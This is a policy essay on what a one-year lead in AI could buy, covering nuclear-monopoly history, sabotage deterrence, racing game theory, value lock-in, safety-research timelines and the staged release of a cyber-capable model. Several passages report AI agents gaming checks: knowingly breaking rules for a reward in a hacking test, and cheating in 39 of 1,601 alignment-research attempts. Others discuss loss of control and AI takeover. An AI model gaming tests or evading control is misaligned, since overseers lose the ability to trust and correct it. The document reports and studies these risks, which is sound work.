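The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to disarm a nuclear power and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can predict this, because people who speculate about what a superintelligence could do might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. That is a fair reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to attack. If no human could understand the AI's plan of attack, the government would have to trust the AI's prediction that it would work.

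Even a disarmed rival might not obey. Mateusz points to North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted every attempt at contact. The example is weak because outsiders have little to gain from subduing the island and could easily do so if they didn't mind killing people. But the racing advocates he discusses want to spread American values by morally acceptable means, and the ability to kill people is of limited use for that.

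### Who controls the AI?

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to give a decisive advantage should worry more about people losing control of it, though they take no position on how likely that is. An AI that could defeat the strongest armies could also defeat its owner. And a developer can get that far ahead only if capability rises extremely fast, so control methods that work at one level may fail at the next before anyone has time to replace them.

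Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made AI research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They think loss of control would be the default outcome if a developer ran such a process at full speed, but this is a judgement, since nobody has run one. Rendall and colleagues cite more direct but more modest evidence, including OpenAI agents that knowingly broke rules to get a reward during a 2026 hacking test. Today's training therefore doesn't reliably prevent disobedience, but this evidence doesn't establish how hard a superintelligence would be to control.

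A country that kept control of its AI would still have to decide which of its citizens gave it orders. Katzke and Futerman point out that a company, a project leader or part of the security services would gain the same advantage over other Americans that the United States gained over China. They think this would make a successful coup far more likely, so a democracy that won the race could still lose its democratic government.

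### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from the summer of 1945 to August 1949. Declassified stockpile figures show that the United States had very few bombs for most of that time.

| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

In 1947, halfway through the US atomic monopoly, crews still had to assemble each bomb by hand, and few aircraft could carry one. In May 1949 a committee set up by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. By June 1950 the United States had more than 260 aircraft that could drop atomic bombs on Soviet targets, but the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb ten months earlier.

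American officials didn't know how long their nuclear lead would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research, warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, spoke of as many as 20. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated this estimate on September 20, 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test. The Soviet leadership had ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and its spies had obtained the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

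In June 1946 the United States tried to replace its temporary nuclear lead with a permanent arrangement. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining. Countries that broke the rules could not use a veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working.

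Baruch's plan put controls first, but the Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and existing stocks destroyed before any controls began. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect. As the Soviets saw it, they would have had to open their territory and stop their research while the Americans still had the bomb. Even if the Americans had kept every promise, only they would have known how to build a bomb if the agreement collapsed.

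The other way to preserve the American nuclear monopoly was to attack the Soviet Union. The historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes.

Americans continued to debate preventive war after their nuclear monopoly ended. Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) shows how seriously they considered it as their nuclear advantage came under threat. In early 1950, Paul Nitze led the drafting of *NSC-68*, a secret review of American strategy. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought the prospect of war "considerably greater" than in the previous autumn. But when the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly advocated starting a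 war to secure peace in August 1950, the government disowned his remarks.

The American atomic monopoly had some value. It let the United States send most of its soldiers home while the Soviet army remained large, and it made the American promise to defend Western Europe more believable. During the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, the United States sent bombers to Britain, and American officials came to believe that this kind of atomic diplomacy had worked. The airlift that kept the city supplied explains the end of the blockade at least as well. The monopoly didn't get the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe or prevent the communist takeovers of Czechoslovakia in 1948 and China in 1949.

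### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI could give a leader a bigger advantage than the atomic bomb gave the United States. Owning the bomb did little to help American scientists invent other weapons, whereas advanced AI could help design every kind of weapon and the next AI. It would also be quicker to deploy. The United States needed four years to get from two bombs to 170, but a developer can copy a finished model onto any suitable chips within hours. The leader could therefore use AI for hacking and other computer work on a large scale long before its lead ran out.

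In other ways an AI leader would be worse off than the United States was in 1945. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, while China and Russia already have them. The American nuclear lead lasted four years, but AI leads in 2026 last months. An AI leader would also have to worry about whether its AI will follow orders.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how much warning rivals get. A nuclear test leaves traces that other countries can detect, which is how the United States found out about the Soviet bomb. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes and missiles, is hard to count and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two countries could therefore both believe they would win a war, and a leader with a real advantage might fail to intimidate a rival that doubted it.

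On balance, the American nuclear monopoly suggests that a one-year lead in AI would not be enough to gain control of a major power. The United States had the bomb for four years before the Soviet Union could retaliate with its own, yet it did not gain control of its rival. Moral reluctance to strike first partly explains this, and a more ruthless government might have attacked. But even in the last months of the monopoly, American planners doubted that their bombs could defeat the Soviet Union.

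### Sabotage before a lead matures

Rivals could sabotage the leader's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff in which any country that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect this from its rivals. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it is already the default situation between the great powers.

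A rival would begin with espionage. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, and the leader might mistake the damage for ordinary bugs because training runs are hard to predict. If this didn't work, the rival could openly attack cooling and power systems with cyberweapons, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The leader could put its data centres underground, but building them would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

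*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that sabotage might be the default. A rival might sabotage the leader's project because it fears what the leader would do with a powerful AI, or that the leader would lose control of it. The threat of sabotage alone could lead countries to avoid provocative projects.

Sabotage is easier to use against a short lead than a long one. A follower that is 12 months behind can catch up by delaying the leader for a total of 12 months while its own work continues.

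Critics doubt that the threat would work, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose 2025 article is titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the article, are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI was obviously undergoing an intelligence explosion.

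A rival might not be able to tell when to act, because AI takes over AI research gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose steeply in 2026, but there was no percentage at which it would have been obvious to Beijing that it was time to act. If a rival waits for proof, the leader may already have trained the dangerous model and hidden copies of it, but if it acts early, it may start a war over an ordinary product.

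The leader in AI is probably also ahead in automated hacking, so it can protect itself better and sabotage the follower more easily. The follower might then have to rely on missiles, which are the most dangerous option.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the standoff safer by agreeing on what response each provocation would bring, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. They compare this with the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences to keep each other vulnerable. The proposals are sensible, but most need the rivals' cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that MAIM stabilises the situation without lengthy treaty negotiations.

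### Whether racing defeats itself

People who justify a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that under these assumptions, a rival should regard an American project as a threat to its existence and try to stop it. In one war game they cite, the countries that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

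Secrecy would not make the lead secure, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the leader's work has more reason to attack. Strict security would probably also concentrate the project in a few places, which makes a single strike more effective.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the leader has no need to race them. The leader might hide its progress, but this is unlikely given the energy, chips and people involved. Or the rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but that would require a close race, leaving the leader no time to spare for safety.

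They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a country thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The country should hold back if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%.

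This result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, *p* would have to be above 50%. If it were worth more than 10, each country would race whatever it expected the other to do, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Katzke and Futerman reject. The disagreement is therefore largely about how good winning alone would be after allowing for war, loss of control and the danger to democracy.

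Katzke and Futerman also show how a frightened government could decide to race anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If the two outcomes are equally bad, building it looks safer. But if the project also had a 15% chance of provoking a catastrophic war, the total risk of building it would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.90, or 23.5%, and holding back would be safer. American restraint might also make a Chinese project less likely.

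Katzke and Futerman's argument is most convincing against an openly declared government project. They think such a project would look very different from civilian AI, so rivals could recognise it. But private companies might bring a country to the same position one product at a time, for commercial reasons and without any decision to seek dominance. Rivals might then see no clear point at which to intervene, and the country would have got there without relying on the assumptions that Katzke and Futerman use to argue against a race.

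### An order that outlasts the lead

Control over rivals could still be temporary. Empires have fallen because rulers died, successors wanted something different, subjects rebelled or outsiders grew stronger. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could remove most of these causes. He guesses that this century could resolve about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be.

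He draws on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define a feature of the world as locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. The feature can still change after that, as long as the range of likely outcomes has become much smaller.

MacAskill summarizes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, then give that AI authority over military and police robots. It would store copies of the AI in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. It would also periodically reload the original to check whether the goals of later versions had drifted. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

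Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill writes that if Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. A government that could design the preferences of new beings, most of them AI, could make sure that everyone wanted the regime to continue, so it wouldn't need to watch its population for signs of revolt.

These methods handle drift and rebellion better than mistakes made at the start. If the original AI misunderstood the constitution, every backup would have the same error, and comparing later versions with the original would not reveal it. Somebody also has to decide when to reload the original, and a faction that gained control of that decision might load something else.

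Outsiders are the larger difficulty. Responding to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson objected that lock-in would require one power to keep stable values, take over and impose its will everywhere. He thought only Bostrom's scenario of a very fast takeoff came close to explaining how that could happen, and he was sceptical of such scenarios. He added that even a lasting ruler of Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

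Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, called lock-in a weak point of his case in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He described his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report backed it up. *AGI and Lock-in* later gave a much fuller argument, but it mostly concerns whether a dominant power could keep its position. It does little to explain how a country with a one-year lead would first come to dominate rivals with nuclear weapons.

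In partial reply, MacAskill points out that lock-in doesn't require a single world ruler. A country could make its own institutions permanent and keep a stable share of global power, especially if defence became much easier than attack. Two rivals could also program their military and police AIs to enforce a treaty between them, provided that each could verify what the other's systems would do. Such a treaty could last indefinitely without either side having won the race.

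## What can a year buy in safety research?

A leading AI developer can use its lead to work more slowly and do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, even if it has no plan to dominate its rivals. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, calls this "burning a lead" in an essay on restraining AI development. A cautious developer can do this alone, without a treaty or law, but only for as long as its lead lasts.

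### How much time a lead buys

Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead and halves its pace of development, while the follower continues at full speed. After 24 months the leader has done 12 months' worth of development and the follower has done 24, so they are level. The leader has spent 24 months on work that would otherwise have taken 12, so it has gained 12 extra months, the same length as its lead.

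The leader can spread its extra time over a longer or shorter period by choosing how much to slow down, but the total is always 12 months. If it stops completely, the follower draws level after 12 months, all of them extra. If it slows to three-quarters speed, the follower draws level after 48 months, in which the leader makes 36 months of progress, so 12 months are again extra.

A leader that slows down keeps its lead for longer if the follower depends on it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and fewer ideas to copy or steal. If 40% of the follower's pace comes from copying, and the leader halves its speed, the follower falls to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8 of its old pace. A follower that starts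 12 months behind catches up when 12 + 0.5*t* = 0.8*t*, which is after 40 months. In that time the leader does 20 months' worth of development at its old pace, so it gains 20 extra months.

More generally, a lead of *L* months gives *L*/(1 − *c*) extra months, where *c* is the share of the follower's pace that comes from copying. The figures in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Leader's speed | Copied share of follower's pace | Follower draws level after | Extra time for the leader |
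|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0% | 24 months | 12 months |
| Zero | 0% | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half | 40% | 40 months | 20 months |
| Zero | 40% | 20 months | 20 months |

AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The formula gives a year only if the copied share is one-third for an eight-month lead, or two-thirds for a four-month lead. The proposals don't explain where the one-year estimate comes from.

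### Would the follower really slow down?

The formula assumes that the follower slows as soon as the leader does. But a follower a year behind can still learn from a year's worth of the leader's models and ideas. If the leader stops development but keeps selling its best model, rivals can keep distilling it until they catch up.

It may be more realistic to assume that copying helps the follower in proportion to the remaining gap. With the same 12-month lead and 40% share, a complete stop then gives the leader about 15 months instead of 20. For an eight-month lead to last a year, 58% of the follower's progress would have to come from copying. For a four-month lead, the share would have to be 94%, which is hard to believe of a country with so many good researchers of its own.

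On the same assumption, slowing down works much better than stopping. A leader that slowed to half speed would gain about 24 extra months, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. By the end, the follower moves at 0.6 of its old pace, only slightly faster than the leader.

Another check is the rough calculation from compute, in which a sevenfold advantage gave a lead of just under nine months. If an American halt cut the follower's efficiency gains from threefold to 1.7-fold a year, the follower would need about 11 months to catch up. With no efficiency gains, it would need 14 to 15 months to catch up by adding chips alone. On these rough figures, a year is plausible if the lead is near the top of AI Futures' range.

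All of this applies to a whole country slowing down. The copying effect helps a single company much less, since followers can keep learning from its American competitors. A company with a seven-week lead also has only about that long to use for safety research.

### What has to stay in reserve

A sensible leader wouldn't plan to spend its whole lead on safety research, partly because it doesn't know exactly how far behind the follower is. Measured lags vary by months, and the follower may have a better system it hasn't released. A leader that spends 12 months when its lead is only eight ends up four months behind.

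AI Futures says the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. That works only if American officials notice in time. Large training runs can take months, so the United States also has to keep enough of its lead to cover the time a restart would take.

Theft is harder to allow for because it could wipe out most of the lead very quickly. AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government. A slowdown gives thieves more time to steal the current model, but it also gives the company more time to improve its security before it builds a more dangerous one. If American companies race to superhuman AI with poor security, China might steal it almost immediately. Slowing down while rushing to improve security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

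The leader also needs time for the most dangerous stage, when AI takes over the work of building its successors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has sorted plans for this period by how much time the people in charge would be able and willing to spend:

- Plan A is a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow down.
- Plan B relies on an American government that will do a great deal to gain time, possibly including sabotage of rival projects.
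- Plan C assumes a responsible company in front, with a lead of one to 12 months and the will to spend it.
- Plan D is for safety staff inside a company that won't slow down for them.

A one-year lead is therefore the best case for Plan C. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of AI Futures would have the company continue until its AI was just capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. The company would then stop and use most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy before letting it manage the development of later systems. It would save the rest because the AI would also need time to work carefully with competitors close behind. Greenblatt and Larsen say the plan's most likely outcome is arguably still an AI takeover.

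If a leader with a 12-month lead sets aside three months for uncertainty about the follower and three for the last stage, six months are left to use. Under the simple formula, those six become ten extra months if the copied share is 40%, and remain six if there is no copying.

### Spending it early or late

A leader can use its lead only once, and *Slowing AI*, a set of notes on when extra time is most useful, lists several reasons to wait before using it. Later models can do more of the safety research, and people will have a better idea of what the dangerous systems look like. Developers will also have an actual system to make safe, which is when they incur the safety tax, the extra time, money or lost performance that a safe version requires.

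AI Futures agrees that time is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion. It criticises one of its own proposals, a fixed limit on the share of compute that companies can use to improve AI, for this reason. The limit would gain time mostly while AI was still fairly weak, when the danger was lower and AI was less help with safety research.

But waiting is risky too, because a government might change its mind, or might still be arguing about whether AI had reached the agreed threshold after AI had passed a more dangerous one. Starting early would give officials and auditors practice and make it easier to slow down again later. If China gets most of its progress by stealing from the United States, an early slowdown would also shrink the US lead very little, since China would slow down as well.

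Some members of the AI Futures team think starting an aggressive slowdown now would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. They all want to try a moderate slowdown, and they are confident in an aggressive one once companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

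Another reason not to wait is that a lead can shrink while its owner saves it, if AI development speeds up for everyone. A fourfold speed-up would cut a 12-month lead to three months. Those three months would allow as much safety research as 12 months do today if AI had also made that research four times as fast, but only as much as six if it had made it twice as fast. Waiting therefore makes most sense for someone who expects AI to speed up safety research about as much as everything else.

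### Work that more labour can't hurry

Carlsmith thinks that how much time alignment needs depends heavily on who does the research. Human researchers are scarce and slow, so a hard problem would take them a very long time. AI could supply far more labour. But he adds that the amount of time available still matters even if AI does most or all of the work.

Some of the work has to happen in order. A project might take people 24 months, with 18 spent reading, writing code and trying out variations, and six spent waiting for a result that determines what they do next. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project takes just under eight months. If the project instead involves six months of active work and 18 of waiting, it still takes almost 19 months, and no amount of AI labour can bring it below 18.

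Anthropic has described a procedure for aligning a new model. Researchers audit the model with many methods in parallel. If they find signs of misalignment, they quickly look for the approximate cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they change the plan. More AI labour can make each audit more thorough, but researchers can't learn from an attempt until it is over. If each round takes six weeks, a year is enough for eight rounds.

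Testing before use needs time too, and passing the tests doesn't guarantee much. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models in 2026, it found that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It could not identify a single root cause. Biased reasoning had become less common in successive models, which the company suspected was due to changes in training. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. Finding out why a model misbehaved, changing the training and checking that the change worked can take longer than the release schedule allows.

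Extra months also do little good if the researchers have no compute. AI Futures suggests that companies might be required to use 70% of their compute to serve customers, 25% for safety research and 5% to make AI more capable. They would have to publish the safety research, because regulators would find it very hard to tell it from capability work. A company that used the 25% to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could use for free. Publishing would be difficult where product designs are secret, so AI Futures would start with a smaller share for safety research, such as 5%, and allow some exceptions.

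The share of compute that goes to safety research can matter more than the length of the delay. Twelve extra months with 5% of a company's compute would give safety researchers less in total than three months with 25%.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The best evidence that AI can do some of this work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study done in an Anthropic fellowship programme. In an earlier project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic tried AI agents on a single open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

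Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and cheating to earn a reward. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open-weight model and shared their results. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not train the model on a stronger model's outputs.

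The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that went from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore close 60% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents and threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

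The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

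Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. The study supports the narrower conclusion that agents can cheaply try far more methods than people can once somebody has built a good test.

The methods may have had harmful side effects that the study couldn't detect. The check on general abilities would usually miss a drop of less than 11 to 13 percentage points, and scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by running the same model again in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from confirmed cheating, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

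In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% that the released model reached after Anthropic's full training. The early version had already had some alignment training, but the weaker model still did useful alignment work on a stronger one, which a leader would need to happen repeatedly.

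A shortage of researchers may no longer be the main obstacle to fixing known failures that can be tested quickly, and a leader might not need a year to fix them. Harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. One chip can run about 17,500 half-hour experiments in a year, but only about 120 three-day ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but they don't shorten a sequence in which each experiment depends on the last. Chen and colleagues worry that this slow feedback could make alignment improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

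### Why a year might not be enough

Nobody knows how big the alignment problem is. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose view Carlsmith discusses, think it is too hard for even the cleverest people alive. They would use a pause to create more intelligent humans and leave alignment to those people. Carlsmith expects biological methods of raising intelligence to take more than a decade. Copying a human brain into a computer might be quicker, but Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that it would take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget. He considers brain copying almost hopeless under Plan C. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a one-year lead would do very little to help solve alignment.

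Carlsmith thinks they are wrong to give up on alignment research by today's researchers and their AI systems. The results on the ten failures support his view a little, but all ten were problems people already knew how to measure. If nobody has noticed a failure, there is no benchmark on which an agent can improve. Kokotajlo's view is in between. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current path won't provide it.

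Other sceptics say that alignment research needs the next, more capable models. Some dangerous behaviour may be absent or too rare to study in today's systems, so researchers limited to them could spend a year on the wrong problems. This is a good argument against a long halt at the present level, but a weaker one against a slowdown. A leader that develops models at half speed still gets the next one, and has twice as long to study it before building another. Carlsmith similarly prefers checks at each level of capability to one long pause after which the race resumes unchanged.

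Even a successful delay postpones whatever good a safe superintelligence could do. Carlsmith compares the delay with the risks people would still face in the meantime. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at roughly 0.1%. On this simple reckoning, another year is worth taking if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy for at least the first few years, assuming everyone slows down and the restraint works well.

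AI Futures Project gives an example with a much larger benefit. It supposes that a full-speed intelligence explosion would carry a 75% risk of irreversible AI takeover, and that strict safety rules could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group offers these numbers only for illustration and says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. A 40% risk would still be terrible, but a year's delay would pass Carlsmith's test even if it reduced the risk by only a thirtieth as much.

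## What can a lead buy in decisions about release and in public policy?

The developer of the most capable model decides who can use it first. It can keep the model in-house, give it only to people who will use it for defence, or sell it with its most dangerous abilities blocked. Each choice protects the public only until somebody else releases an equivalent model without those limits. A government that learns early what the model can do has about that long to prepare.

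### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix security flaws in important software. TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI driven cyberattacks* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

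The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

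By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. *Expanding Project Glasswing* also announced that Anthropic was adding about 150 partner organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

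Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Repairs by these partners therefore protect many people who never use Mythos. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced security tools. Its 200 or so partners were at most about a thousandth of that number.

Adding partners gives the model to more defenders but also creates more places where someone could steal or misuse it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic, on national security grounds, not to widen access.

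### How long the head start lasted

Axios reports that Anthropic had expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. It took about three weeks. On April 30 AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

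In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. The new version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5, and also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. Anthropic therefore probably still had some advantage, although ten attempts are too few to measure it well.

Defenders may have kept their head start even after GPT-5.5 ended Anthropic's exclusive position, because OpenAI put strict limits on the public version and gave less restricted versions only to defenders it had vetted. Attackers gain much more from an open-weight model of the same quality, because they can remove its safeguards and its developer can't take it back.

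It is harder to say when such a model appeared. Sivesind's *Alert* (2026), in the security publication SecureWorld, reported that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, was roughly as good as Mythos at finding flaws. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's overall hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model from February. Both findings can be true, because an attacker who has found a flaw still has to work out how to exploit it and move through the network.

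Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 by July 27. Kimi K3 had finished the simulation The Last Ones only once in ten attempts, and its average progress was much closer to Opus 4.6's than to Mythos's. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. By then, four publicly available closed models had also finished the simulation.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 may have been the first open-weight model at the level of Mythos, according to Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI and says he is not a security expert (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert 2026). He doesn't give a release date, but a few weeks before October 30 he wrote that the weights had been out for over a month, which puts the release in about the first half of September or earlier.

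| Event | Time since the Mythos announcement |
|---|---|
| AISI reports that GPT-5.5 has finished The Last Ones | 23 days |
| Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, level with a model from February | 10 weeks |
| Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi K3, which finished once in ten attempts | 16 weeks |
| GLM-5.3 is available, at the level of Mythos in Lambert's view | about 5 months |

If Lambert is right, defenders had about five months before anyone could download an equivalent model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly describes the lag of open models as time for defenders to prepare. The estimate doesn't account for attackers who stole access to a closed model or bypassed its safeguards.

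### Five months to repair the software

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until the maintainers write a fix (a patch) and users install it. Anthropic says researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch is ready sooner, about 45 days after the patch comes out. The delay gives users time to install the patch before attackers learn the details.

Suppose a partner found a flaw on April 7, the maintainers needed 60 days to write a patch, and users needed another 45 days to install it. The process would end on July 21, six days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi K3. If a partner that joined in June found a flaw on its first day, the same process would end in mid-September, when GLM-5.3 was probably already available.

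Repairs to open-source software began slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), a message by Alan Coopersmith to a security mailing list, reproduces Anthropic's figures for May 22. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 97 of the flaws, or 6%. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy" about the data, because almost none of the flaws had patches. He also criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

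There are innocent explanations. Many of the reports were at most a few weeks old, and Anthropic might not have known about every patch. Publishing the details of unpatched flaws would also have helped attackers. But without those details, outsiders couldn't check how serious the flaws were. In June Anthropic said that the slowest part of security work was now checking, reporting and patching flaws, and that many partners were also using Mythos to write patches.

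A longer lead would help most if maintainers used the extra months to clear this backlog. If they can fix only a fixed number of flaws a month, a model that is better at finding flaws mainly lengthens the backlog. Paying for more maintainers, or using AI to write and check patches, could then help as much as several more months of restricted access.

The value of the head start also depends on how much damage the model would otherwise have done. Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. As evidence, he pointed out that little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. Many critical flaws then became public in October, including some in the software platform GitLab. Researchers at Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox.

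Lambert largely stood by his view afterwards, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. More published flaws can mean that defenders are doing their job, so the October wave doesn't prove greater harm. Defenders had also been using Mythos for five months by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. Their repairs may partly explain GLM-5.3's limited effect, so that effect is weak evidence of what a leak in April would have done.

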